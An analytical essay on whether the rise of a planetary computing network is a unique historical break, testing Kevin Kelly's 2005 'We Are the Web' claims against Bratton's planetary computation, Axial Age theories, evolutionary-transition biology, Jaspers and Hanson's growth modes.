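# Whether the Emergence of a Planetary Computing System Is a One-Time Break in History

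## The claim and its terms

The planetary computing system is all the world's linked computers, networks, sensors and data centres, together with the people who use them, considered as a single system. It took shape within living memory. Writers on the philosophy of history and on the long-term future disagree about its place in history. Some regard its emergence as an event that happens once in the life of a planet. Others regard it as one in a series of upheavals, a late effect of an earlier upheaval, or not a break at all.

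The boldest claim that a planetary computing system is a one-time break in history appeared in Kevin Kelly's *We Are the Web*, published in the American magazine *Wired* in August 2005. Kelly argued that the inhabitants of a planet wire its parts into one large Machine only once, and that people now alive are witnessing it. The Machine may run faster later, he wrote, "but there is only one time when it is born". He expected people three thousand years from now to rank the present with the Axial Age of religion and the birth of modern science. Kelly, who had edited *Wired* in the 1990s, wrote the essay for the tenth anniversary of the stock-market launch of Netscape, whose browser opened the web to the general public.

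### The parts of the system

Suppose a woman in Lisbon opens a street map on her phone. The phone sends a request by radio to a nearby mast, and underground fibre carries it to a landing station, the building near the coast where undersea cables come ashore. There a laser flashes billions of times a second into a glass fibre about as thin as a hair. For most of the ocean crossing, the cable around the fibre is no wider than a garden hose, according to TeleGeography, a firm that maps telecommunications networks. On the far shore the signal goes to a data centre, a building full of servers, and one of them sends back the piece of the map she wanted.

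Satellites supplied the photographs in the map and the signals the phone uses to work out its position. They carry very little of the traffic between continents, because sending a unit of data by satellite costs about 2,800 times as much as sending it by cable, according to TeleGeography. Software connects the parts through shared rules for splitting data into packets, giving every machine an address, and rerouting packets when a line fails.

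Antikythera's *Planetary Computation*, a statement of purpose from a research programme under the theorist Benjamin Bratton, divides all this into six layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. The woman is a User, though a program can be one too, and the map on the screen is an Interface. The numbers the network uses to find her phone belong to the Address layer. The mast and the streets around it are part of the City, and the distant servers are part of the Cloud. The Earth layer lies beneath the others and supplies the energy and materials, and the system's sensors also measure it.

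Bratton calls the whole planetary-scale computation, and he and Kelly differ on whether it is one thing. Kelly's Machine is a single computer, and every phone or laptop is a window onto it. Antikythera describes an "accidental" structure that people planned only in irregular steps and whose parts make use of one another, and it rejects the idea of a single megamachine. It also describes a split, dated to about 2017, into rival regional systems, with one on American platforms, one on Chinese platforms, and India, the Gulf, Russia and Europe setting their own courses.

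That split matters to Kelly's claim, because a planet that ends up with five separate machines has not made a single one. It probably does not refute the claim, because the rival systems still exchange data by the same addressing rules and largely over the same cables. Like the world's telephone networks, they are connected as one system but remain separate in ownership and law. But Kelly also wrote that humans were linking their minds into "a single thing", and connection alone seems too little for that.

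### Its present size

The International Telecommunication Union, or ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. When Kelly wrote, he put the number at 1 billion, a sixth of humanity. That was close to the ITU's figure for 2005 of just over 1 billion, or 15%, as reported in *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

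Two billion people, 24% of the world's population, are still offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Lack of coverage explains little of this, since ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. Even if the remaining 3% are all offline, seven in eight of the people offline live where they could in principle connect. Price is one obstacle. In the least developed countries, the median cost of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per head, against a widely used target of 2%.

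There is no good single count of devices. Kelly gave a figure of 1 billion active personal computers in 2005. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reports about 3 billion subscriptions to 5G, the newest generation of mobile network, and says these are a third of all mobile broadband subscriptions. That implies a total of about 9 billion, more than the number of people. Subscriptions don't correspond exactly to devices, and neither figure includes the sensors and chips inside cars, meters and factory machines.

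The undersea part of the network is easier to measure. About 500 cables run for more than 1.7 million kilometres, enough to circle the equator 42 times, and carry over 99% of international data traffic, according to ITU's *Porto Summit drives critical cooperation on submarine cable resilience* (2026). Counts vary with what they include. TeleGeography lists 596 systems in service and another 112 announced, while its wall map (2026) shows 694, including planned ones. Cables break about four times a week worldwide, mostly because people damage them by accident.

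Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is roughly half of what Japan uses. The IEA puts their share of world electricity demand at 1.5%, which is consistent with its figure of 32,402 terawatt-hours for world generation that year, reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*.

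Spread evenly over the year, 485 terawatt-hours is a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives the agency's estimate of total capacity as about 120 gigawatts, more than double that. The gap is partly due to the capacity figure being the later one, but operators also tend to ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and fill their buildings with servers gradually. Capacity therefore overstates how much computing is done, and electricity use is the safer measure.

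### What counts as a discontinuity

Something can be very large without being a break with the past. Kelly uses *discontinuity* to mean a turning point in history, but the word covers at least four different things, and a period may show one without the others.

A break in level is a jump in how much there is of something. A break in rate is a change in how fast it grows, which can be hard to see at first. A quantity that stands at 100 and grows by 1% a year reaches 101 after one year and 201 after 70. If growth rises to 3% when the quantity is at 100, it reaches 103 after one year and 792 after 70.

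Now suppose the quantity doubles overnight to 200 instead, then continues to grow at its old 1%. The jump keeps it ahead of the quantity growing at 3% for 35 years, after which it falls behind and stays behind. Someone who compared the two events after ten years would call the jump the turning point, but the change in growth rate has the larger effect over a century.

A break in kind is the arrival of something new in character, such as writing, which was more than an increase in talk. This is the hardest sort of break to test, because the result depends heavily on how the thing is described. The web, for example, can accurately be described as a shared memory for the species, which makes it a new kind of thing, or as a way of sending messages, which makes it a faster telegraph.

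A break in influence is a period when people's actions determine an unusually large share of what happens later. It need not change any statistic at the time. A few hundred people arguing over which texts belong in a scripture do not affect population or trade, but they may shape how millions live a thousand years later. To show that such a break occurred, one has to say what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe.

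Kelly does not choose among these senses. When he writes of "a new mind for an old species", he means a break in kind, and when he writes that history hinges on such moments, he means a break in influence. He also says the Machine is more powerful than any earlier invention, which is a claim about level. In his closing paragraphs he does not claim that anything now grows at a permanently higher rate. This matters because economic statistics can be used to test for breaks in level and rate, but are much less useful for studying breaks in kind or influence.

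### What counts as one-time

The word *one-time* is just as loose. In its weakest sense it means a first occurrence, and everything that happens has a first occurrence. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first ascent of Everest in 1953, and nobody can make the first ascent again, even though thousands of people have climbed the mountain since.

An event is unrepeatable if nothing of the same sort can happen after it, and irreversible if nobody can undo it. An event can be either one without the other, though people confuse the two. A firework goes off only once, but the sky is dark again a minute later. Extinction is permanent for each species, but it happens to many species.

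An unequalled event is one that nothing else matches in size or importance. If "nothing else" includes future events, calling an event unequalled is both a judgement about the past and a prediction that no later event will match it.

The differences matter in practice for a computer network. Suppose a catastrophe destroyed the planetary computing system and people built another a few centuries later. The emergence of the original system would still be the first such event, but it would have been reversed and repeated, and the second system might well be larger.

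### Two claims of different strength

Kelly writes that there is only one time when a planet's inhabitants *first* wire up its parts. Read strictly, this is true only because anything can happen for the first time just once, and it would be equally true of the first railway or the first postal service. A more substantial claim would be that the event is unrepeatable or irreversible, but he gives no reason for either in that sentence. The remark that the Machine may later run faster assumes that the Machine will last.

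A few lines later, Kelly makes a different claim. He writes that discontinuities arrive "every few centuries" and that later ages will see the years around 2000 as "another such era". This claim has real content because it could be false. The web might turn out to matter about as much as the telegraph did. But the claim is more modest in one respect, because it treats the event as one of several such discontinuities. Kelly names the Axial Age, the invention of modern science and the American Revolution as earlier examples.

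The philosopher Karl Jaspers called the years from 800 to 200 BCE the Axial Age. He held that lasting religions and philosophies arose in parallel across Eurasia during that period. Kelly mentions Confucius, Zoroaster, the Buddha and the later Jewish patriarchs (Jaspers had the Hebrew prophets in mind), and adds that few world religions began afterwards.

Historians who treat the changes in European knowledge of nature between roughly 1540 and 1700 as a single turning point usually call them the Scientific Revolution. It runs from Copernicus, who argued that the earth moves round the sun, to Newton, who explained the motions of the planets and of falling bodies with the same laws.

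These examples fit poorly with an interval of a few centuries. Kelly lists nothing in the more than 1,700 years between the end of the Axial Age and the start of the Scientific Revolution, but the Scientific Revolution, the American Revolution and the web all fall within the last 500 years. He may not have meant the list to be complete. Still, if a discontinuity occurs every few centuries, as he says, and we take that to mean every 300 years, about ten more would occur before the observers he imagines look back.

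In the same passage, Kelly also predicts that people will recognise the birth of the Machine as the largest, most complex and most surprising event on the planet, which comes close to calling it unequalled. He does not contradict himself, because an event can belong to a series and also be the biggest in it. But the Machine would then have to outrank the ten or so discontinuities still to come as well as those already past, and the idea of a first wiring does not help to show that it would.

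People on all sides can accept that the planet is wired for the first time only once, but they otherwise divide into four positions. The first is the strong form of Kelly's claim, that the emergence of the planetary computing system is unrepeatable, irreversible or unequalled, and not merely first. The second is that it is one transition in a series, with comparable ones behind it and perhaps ahead. Kelly himself comes close to this view when he writes of another such era. The third is that the great break came earlier in history and the network is one of its consequences. The fourth is that history has no breaks of this sort. On this view, change is continuous, or at least too uneven to divide cleanly, and later writers imposed the famous turning points on it.

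## The case that a planetary computer is born only once

Kelly never set out his argument step by step, but it depends on three premises: that networked machines and the people who use them form one thing, that this thing thinks in a way nothing on the planet did before, and that such a thing emerges on a planet only once.

### Kelly's argument

The idea that networked machines form a single computer began as a slogan. In 1988 John Gage of the computer maker Sun Microsystems said that "the network is the computer", meaning that bigger machines elsewhere could do the hard work for a cheap machine on a desk. Kelly took the phrase almost literally and described the web as the operating system of a "megacomputer", with billions of human minds among its parts.

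In Kelly's account, the new way of thinking comes from people using the network. Someone who labels a photograph "heron" on the picture-sharing site Flickr connects a word to an image. Someone who clicks on a link marks it as worth following, and Kelly put the number of clicks at 100 billion a day. He pointed out that no part of the brain programs the rest and that brain cells organise themselves through use. He thought the network would begin to learn in the same way. He also cited Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who had come to believe that the first real artificial intelligence would emerge from the global network rather than from a stand-alone machine.

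This part of the essay has held up best, though not quite as he expected. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from the accumulated output of human social thought, as Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Much of that output came from the web, so people did teach machines by posting, captioning and linking. But companies train these models in their own data centres, and each model is a program with an owner, separate from the web and from other models.

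Kelly supported the idea of a thinking network by comparing the web to a brain. He counted more than 600 billion web pages and treated each as a neuron and its links as synapses, the junctions between neurons. That gave him about a trillion synapses among the static pages alone. He wrote that the brain has about 100 times as many, but that the Machine, unlike the brain, doubles in size every few years. It would close a hundredfold gap in a little over 13 years if it doubled every two years, and in about 20 if it doubled every three. By his measure, the network probably overtook the brain between 2018 and 2025, without any notable event to mark the change.

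He also multiplied a billion personal computers by a billion transistors each to get a quintillion. He added that the whole system had already passed 20 petahertz, or 20 quadrillion cycles a second, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had calculated as the threshold for potential intelligence. A billion computers would reach that total at only 20 megahertz each, a speed ordinary desktop machines could run at by about 1990.

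These sums measure only size. A neuron receives signals, combines them, and either fires or doesn't, many times a second, whereas a stored web page does nothing until someone opens it. A billion computers running unrelated spreadsheets aren't performing one computation. Kelly's estimate of the Machine's speed has the same fault. He reasoned that a network handling a million emails a second runs at 1 megahertz, but a processor's clock keeps its parts in step, and the emails are unrelated. The comparison shows at most that the network would be large enough to think if size were sufficient.

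### The predictions for 2015

Kelly also made predictions with a date on them, and these are a better test of whether the network behaves like one machine.

He expected that by 2015 desktop operating systems would be largely irrelevant and the web would be the only operating system worth writing software for. But Microsoft released Windows 10 that July, and most office computers still ran some version of Windows. He was more wrong about smartphones, since programmers in 2015 were writing apps for Apple's iOS and Google's Android, which could not run each other's programs. He was right that people would care less about which device they used, because by then almost anything with a browser could open their email and documents.

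Kelly also predicted that the Machine would have an immune system to weed out spam and eliminate viruses and denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a site offline) as soon as anyone launched them. This prediction failed. In October 2016 attackers cut many Americans off from Twitter, Netflix and other sites with the help of Mirai, a program that had taken over huge numbers of cameras, video recorders and home routers. Seven months later a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Mirai is also awkward for Kelly because he had expected cheap chips in everyday products to make the network complex enough to learn, and attackers used those products against it.

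He predicted that no one would be a consumer. Everyone would upload far more than they downloaded, and the average person alive would write a song, a book and a program and make a video. In 2015 more than half of humanity was still offline. Those online did post an enormous amount of amateur material, as he had foreseen, but they mostly watched and read. Netflix alone accounted for more than a third of evening download traffic in North America that year. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that a tenth of adult American Twitter users wrote 80% of the tweets from that group, which shows that average output can be high even when most people contribute very little.

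Kelly's last prediction was that many people cut off from the Machine would not feel like themselves, "as if they'd had a lobotomy". In a 2015 Pew survey of American smartphone owners, 46% said they couldn't live without their phones and 54% said they didn't always need them. People can say they couldn't live without a phone without feeling that they would lose their identity. But the prediction can't be shown to be false, because Kelly didn't specify how many people he meant by "many".

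Kelly thought the network as a whole was unlikely to stop running in the following decade, and it never has.

The predictions that did worst, a common operating system and an immune system, describe things the network would have if it worked as one machine. The predictions that it would run without a break and fill up with amateur video require only that it be big and well connected. A defender could say that 2015 was too early, since filters now stop most spam and some companies absorb floods of traffic automatically. But they do this as separate businesses protecting their own customers, which seems different from an immune system that protects the whole network.

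### A planet that knows itself

Bratton is interested in what people can find out with the system, and his argument doesn't need it to be a single Machine. *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation* (Bratton, 2025), a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, starts from a distinction made by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Some technologies, such as the bulldozer, matter for what they do, and others matter for what they reveal, such as the telescope, which helped Galileo show that the earth is not the centre of the universe. Bratton places computation in both groups.

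Bratton's main example is climate science. Nobody can see the climate directly, so researchers use satellites and ocean sensors to measure its present state, ice cores to study its past, and supercomputers to simulate how it changes. They can work out how much of the warming people have caused by comparing simulations that include human emissions with simulations that leave them out. Bratton concludes that the scientific concept of climate change is an accomplishment of planetary computation, and that the idea of the Anthropocene, a geological epoch in which human effects dominate, is indirectly one too.

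He adds that people and their machines are products of the earth, so when they discover these things, the earth is discovering them about itself. Antikythera's *Planetary Sapience* calls intelligence "something a planet does". In an essay with the same title, Bratton imagines a sped-up film of the planet's 4.5 billion years, in which a "smart exoskeleton" of satellites and cables appears in the last moments. He returned to the film in *The Noocene*, which Antikythera (2025) published in its journal and describes as an essay about the future of the noosphere. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used that word for the layer of influence that collective thought exerts on the planet.

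The climate example is a good one, but Bratton overstates it. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6 degrees. In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar used readings from weather stations around the world to argue that warming had already begun. The basic idea therefore came before electronic computers. Antikythera seems right to make the more careful claim, elsewhere on the same page, that the *holistic* view of the planet and of human effects on it would be impossible without satellites, sensors and simulations.

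The step from people knowing something to the planet knowing it is harder to accept. If one engineer in Lisbon learns that part of the city is sinking, Lisbon doesn't know it yet. We might say the city knows once its council, engineers and residents have begun to act on the information together. By that standard, the earth's knowledge of its climate is partial at best.

Still, discovery offers something Kelly's essay lacks, a reason why the event might be irreversible. People who have learned that they are changing the climate can't unlearn it unless they lose both the records and everyone who understands them. But Bratton doesn't treat the discovery as unique. He uses Freud's term "Copernican traumas", in the plural, for discoveries that remove humans from the centre of the picture. In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, an interview with Nils Gilman of the magazine *Noema*, Bratton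 dates the system to the mid-twentieth century and sees both continuity and "qualitative breaks" between it and the earlier railways and telephone cables.

Bratton comes closest to a one-time claim when he writes about danger. He argues that intelligence has created many of the conditions that now threaten it, and that it must change course or risk extinction. If he is right, the present has unusual influence over what follows, whether or not anything unique emerged in it.

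### Writing, computation and a second Axial Age

The Berggruen Institute, the think tank that houses Antikythera, also publishes the magazine *Noema*. The introduction to the magazine's Fall 2026 issue, *Noema VII*, extends Bratton's argument from science to religion. It argues that in the first Axial Age, writing let people store thoughts outside their heads and examine them at a distance. They could then step back from the myths of their tribe and develop philosophies and ethical systems meant for everyone. The philosopher Charles Taylor calls this stepping back the "great dis-embedding".

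Planetary computation is supposed to play the role that writing played in the first Axial Age. It shows people the earth as one self-regulating system that includes them, so they again see themselves as part of the nature they learned to stand apart from in that age. The introduction quotes Bratton on climate models as its main evidence, so it develops his view rather than supporting it independently.

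The dates weaken the parallel. Scribes in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BCE, some 2,400 years before the Axial Age began. They wrote "mostly receipts", as Bratton told his Long Now audience. If computation took as long to change religion as writing did, the change would come around the year 4400. The Indian case is worse for the theory, because reciters passed down the Upanishads and the Buddha's teachings from memory for centuries before anyone wrote them down. Writing may have helped these ideas last and spread without causing them.

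The Berggruen Institute's introduction admits that the mood of the present looks nothing like a spiritual awakening. It replies that an axial transformation, by its nature, emerges in opposition to the existing order. That makes the thesis very hard to test, since both agreement and hostility would count in its favour. (Jaspers himself did not regard the age of technology as a second Axial Age.)

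Otto Scharmer, who works on change in organisations, dissents in the same issue. In *We May Be Entering A Second Axial Age*, he agrees that the present crisis is comparable to the one that produced the first Axial Age, but denies that computation is the way through it. He argues that AI knows the world only from the outside, as a set of objects, and he distinguishes this from the knowledge that living beings share with one another and from a group's awareness of itself. Scharmer, who grew up on a farm, compares the spread of the outside view to industrial farming, which gets high yields from a single crop while it exhausts the soil. He hopes for a shift in "collective interiority" through assemblies, schools and conversation.

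His evidence is mostly about AI. He writes that models trained on the output of other models get worse, so they depend on a continuing supply of human writing, yet more than 74% of new web pages already contain AI-generated text. This is a reasonable worry about chatbots, but it has little bearing on the satellites and climate models that Bratton's argument depends on. And if one way of knowing did displace all the others across the planet, that would be a discontinuity as large as any Kelly imagined, though a bad one.

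In *What Might The Next Axial Age Look Like?* (2026), Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema*, asks whether planetary computation might produce the awareness that Scharmer wants by showing people how much they depend on one another. The two men disagree about whether learning such facts changes how people behave. On climate, the record so far favours Scharmer. Scientists have used simulations to warn of warming for decades, yet global emissions are higher now than when the warnings began.

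### A major evolutionary transition

Biologists have a stricter account of how separate units combine into a larger one. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced a series of such changes, from the first groups of replicating molecules to human societies with language. Their best-known criterion is that units that could reproduce on their own before the transition can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside a host cell. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also looked for a division of labour among the parts and for new ways of storing and passing on information.

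Some biologists think digital technology belongs in the series. Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp argued in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) that digital information replicates accurately and recombines freely, and that there was by then nearly as much of it as there is information in living things. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI might come to depend on each other so deeply that natural selection would act on the two as a unit.

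The planetary computing system does worst on the criterion of reproduction. Two billion people are offline and still have children, and everyone else could keep having them if the network failed. Computers never reproduced independently, though factories now need computers and networks to make more of them. Machines and industry do depend on each other, but this has not made people parts of a larger organism.

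The network has a division of labour, since cable engineers, web designers and chip factories all do different work that the others need. The same was true of farmers, potters and scribes in the first cities, so this criterion doesn't show that the network is something new.

The system meets the information criterion best. A digital copy can be exact, costs almost nothing, and can reach another continent in a fraction of a second. But people have passed on information outside their genes since they first spoke, so by this criterion computing continues a sequence that runs through speech and writing.

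According to later work on the transitions, a whole must also keep conflict among its parts in check, as a body does when it destroys most cells that might become cancers. The Mirai botnet, the WannaCry ransomware and the network's division into rival American and Chinese systems are signs that the network does this badly.

A deeper difficulty is that natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of offspring. There is only one planetary computing system, with no rivals and no offspring, so it can't evolve in this way. Critics made the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, the chemist James Lovelock's proposal that living things keep the earth habitable through feedback. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) note the objection in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* and point to later work on mechanisms that might select for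 stabilising feedback across a whole planet. One idea is selection over time, in which an arrangement of life that ruins its own surroundings collapses and another takes its place, until one happens to last.

This reply would hurt Kelly's case more than it helped. If planetary computers become stable by collapsing and being replaced, a planet has several of them in turn, and the first is only the first attempt. The other possible reply is to look for the population inside the system, among rival companies, national networks or programs, which vary, compete and copy one another. But then selection shapes the parts, and the whole system is the environment they compete in, as a forest is for its trees.

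Evans and colleagues accept something close to this. They compare the rise of AI to earlier major transitions and expect the result to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humanity. In the earlier "intelligence explosions" they describe, primates formed larger groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people who would never meet. They say a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the system as a whole was doing. AI extends this sequence, and they expect it to grow like a city rather than as "a single meta-mind". They also report that some AI models reason by simulating an argument among several points of view. This is suggestive, but how one model solves puzzles is weak evidence about how a planetary system would work. The essay, which Bratton co-wrote, supports Kelly's belief that a new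 kind of thinking has appeared, but counts against the ideas that it is one thing and that it happens only once.

Frank and colleagues leave reproduction aside and ask what it would take for a planet to be intelligent. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that works at the scale of the planet and forms part of how its systems function. Such a planet would have five properties:

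- Its intelligence emerges from the interaction of its parts.
- Information flows through networks that link its living and non-living systems.
- That information means something to the systems that use it.
- Its parts adapt to one another and to the patterns they jointly create.
- It maintains the conditions that it needs to continue.

They judge that the earth today shows the first four to some degree but lacks self-maintenance. They call it an "immature technosphere" and rate it less intelligent, on the whole, than the living planet was before industry.

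To show what is missing, they use a ratio from an earlier model of a civilisation that changes its own climate:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, P is emissions per person, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the change in temperature that the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above 1, the population pushes the climate out of the tolerable range faster than the planet's own processes can respond. In one run for an earth-like planet, the crisis begins around the year 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. The model is far too simple for that date to be a forecast, but it shows that maturity would involve deliberately keeping γ below 1.

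The closest thing to a success they cite is the response to the thinning of the ozone layer, when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. They call even this only "nascent", because the decisions came from individuals and governments acting separately. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) adopts a similar condition from the geologist Peter Haff, who coined the word *technosphere*. It reports his argument that the technosphere must deal with its own waste before it can become a lasting layer of the earth.

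If self-maintenance is what makes a planet one thinking thing, then the birth Kelly announced in 2005 has not happened yet and may never happen. Inference's *Planetary Intelligence*, a critical essay on the paper, doubts that the question has a good answer. It objects that nobody knows how to rank the intelligence of a jungle against that of a desert, let alone one biosphere against another. It also points out that astronomers have found no trace of a mature technosphere anywhere else, and it calls the whole story a useful fiction. The paper does claim less than a finished theory would, since Frank and his co-authors describe it as a "thought experiment", according to the University of Rochester, where he works.

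### Why a first might matter

Every first happens only once, so to show that this one matters, Kelly needs the further premise that the first planetary computer restricts what can come after it. It might do so in two ways.

The first planetary computer could leave no room for a second. In a letter of 1871, Charles Darwin suggested that nobody sees life starting afresh because existing creatures would eat or absorb the ingredients. Something similar happens with networks. A new network is usually worth more to its users if it connects to the existing one, and once it connects, it is part of the same system. This would prevent a second planetary computer from emerging for as long as the first lasts, though a catastrophe might make another possible.

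Or choices made at the start could persist. The engineers who specified the internet's addressing scheme in 1981 allowed for about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people now online. Others published a replacement with far more addresses in the 1990s, yet much of the network still uses the old scheme, with many devices sharing one address. If early decisions about who owns the planetary system, what it records and who may speak on it persisted in the same way, the people present at its start would have an influence that no later generation could match.

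Kelly argues for neither. The closest he comes to arguing for permanence is a story about Amish farmers who had no electricity or telephones at home but advertised their barbecue grills on a website, which they accessed from a public library terminal. He took this as a mark of "irreversible acceptance". The story shows how widely the web had spread by 2005, but a technology can reach everyone and still change completely afterwards.

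Kelly's essay also contains a counterexample. Until 1991 the internet's rules prohibited commercial business, and many of the programmers who ran it considered it a gift to humanity. The National Science Foundation, the American agency that paid for its main lines, opened it fully to commerce in 1995. Ten years later Kelly was marvelling at eBay's 1.4 billion auctions a year. The addressing scheme has outlasted the ban on commerce by three decades, which suggests that the network's early years settled its technical design more firmly than its purposes.

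## The view that this is one transition in a series

Someone can accept that the planetary computing system is a real break with the past and still think such breaks recur. Kelly partly accepts this, since he lists earlier discontinuities, but he never explains what they have in common. Other writers have tried to explain it, and their lists of breaks differ considerably.

### Jaspers's four beginnings

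In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949, in English 1953), Karl Jaspers describes four occasions on which humanity seems to have started afresh. The first, which he calls the Promethean age, brought speech, tools and fire. The second brought the early civilisations of Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley and China, which organised irrigation centrally. The third was the Axial Age, which Jaspers named, and the fourth is the age of science and technology.

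Jaspers did not rank the transitions equally. He called the Axial Age "the most deep cut dividing line in history" and said it gave world history the only structure that had lasted, "at least until our own time". That qualification leaves open whether the structure still holds. In the introduction, he also describes his own age as one of "the most incisive significance", so much so that people need the whole of history to measure it.

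Even so, he did not call it a second Axial Age. He pictured history as two long breaths. The first ran from the discovery of fire through the early civilisations to the Axial Age and its consequences. The second began with modern science and technology, a new Promethean age, and might one day lead to a second Axial Age. *Cultural and Anthropological Patterns in the Axial Age* (Wirtz, 2019) quotes him describing that later age as "still remote and invisible to us". In this scheme, the steam engine and the power station correspond to the discovery of fire, and no counterparts to Confucius or the Buddha have yet appeared.

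Jaspers had two reasons for this. Writing just after the Second World War, he thought his own time was great in science and technology but poor in spirit. He was also astonished that three regions had made the same leap in the Axial Age without knowing of one another, whereas modern science began in Europe and spread from there. Wirtz adds that the Axial Age produced several views of the world, while science and technology tend to bring everyone under a single view. By these standards, the internet is unlikely to be a second Axial Age, because it spread from a few places and works only where everyone follows the same technical rules.

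Wirtz thinks Jaspers would have seen today's communications technology as a consequence of the modern age, which would place the network within the fourth beginning. The sociologist John Torpey, as Wirtz describes his scheme, instead counts three Axial Ages: a moral one in antiquity, a technological and scientific one around 1750, and a mental one happening now through computing, artificial intelligence and robotics. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between the two counts. Readers will side with Jaspers if they think the steam engine and the computer belong to one long event, and with Torpey if they think replacing thought is different from replacing muscles.

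Jaspers did see the present as new in one way, because humanity is taking the second breath as a whole, whereas separate peoples took the first in parallel. A network that reaches every continent fits that description better than anything that existed in 1949.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University modelled two million years of world output as a short series of growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval until a faster mode takes over.

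Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so the figures start from population. Most people used to live close to subsistence, so output grew about as fast as population. The economist Brad DeLong had used this to turn old population estimates into estimates of output. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE, which gave him 54 data points.

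A new mode of growth can overtake an old one even if it starts much smaller. Suppose one savings account holds £1,000 and doubles every hundred years, while another holds £1 and doubles every ten. For decades the small account makes almost no difference to the total. After about 111 years it becomes the larger one, and the total's growth rate gradually approaches its own. Hanson thinks farming grew in much the same way, inside a world of hunters for several thousand years before it dominated.

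His preferred model also lets a changeover be sudden or gradual. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger *a* makes the transition sharper, and an *a* close to 0 makes it very slow. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For the transition to industry he estimated 0.094, and he suggests that industry and farming complemented each other.

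The model gives these figures, with Hanson's doublings converted into multiples:

| What grew | Time to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | not applicable |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | about 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | about 190 times |
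| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 145 times | over 580 times so far |

Hanson then asked what another change of the same kind would look like. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Dividing that by each of the three past speed-ups gives 15, 9 and 16 days, so the world economy would double roughly every two weeks.

Estimates of when the next mode will arrive vary widely. If industry added only as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and another way of measuring how long a mode lasts gives dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson first concluded that a change within a century was likely, but in the December 2000 version he wrote only that the evidence "weakly suggests" it (Hanson 2000).

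Hanson's growth modes do not include the internet. He points out that many things grow faster than the economy, and that nearly all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match. Computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and he saw this as a hint of how a faster mode might work. On that reading, the planetary computing system could be the beginning of the next mode, just as the first planted fields were the beginning of farming but changed total output very little at the time. It could also be one of the many fast-growing things that slow down.

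### How much the growth figures can bear

Human output has changed mode only twice, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third speed-up by including the growth of animal brains, which he admits is not obviously comparable.

Even if we count it, we can infer little about a fourth case from three. Suppose all the speed-ups come from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes. Then the next one is equally likely to hold any of the four ranks in size. It has a one-in-two chance of being the largest or the smallest, and so falling outside the range seen so far, and we can't infer from the first three how far outside it would fall. Without the brains, the chance rises to two in three. A forecast of nine to sixteen days is far more precise than three cases can support (Hanson called the precision remarkable).

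The number of modes is also partly a matter of choice. Hanson fitted a second model, a simple sum of four modes with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the model he preferred, and it had the same number of adjustable quantities. Under this model, the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. He disliked the 58-year mode because it matches nothing obvious in history and seems only to smooth the transition to industry.

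That complaint is fair, but the four-mode model did better on his own test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. However, the four-mode model gives industry a natural growth rate of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson says this is because the transition to industry is not yet complete.

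Hanson had reached different answers before. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, dated June 1998, he wrote that a new growth mode might come within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson 1998). In an essay dated the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner*, he put the change about a century and a half away. That essay used a different model, in which people's impatience holds growth down until some technology makes investment pay far better.

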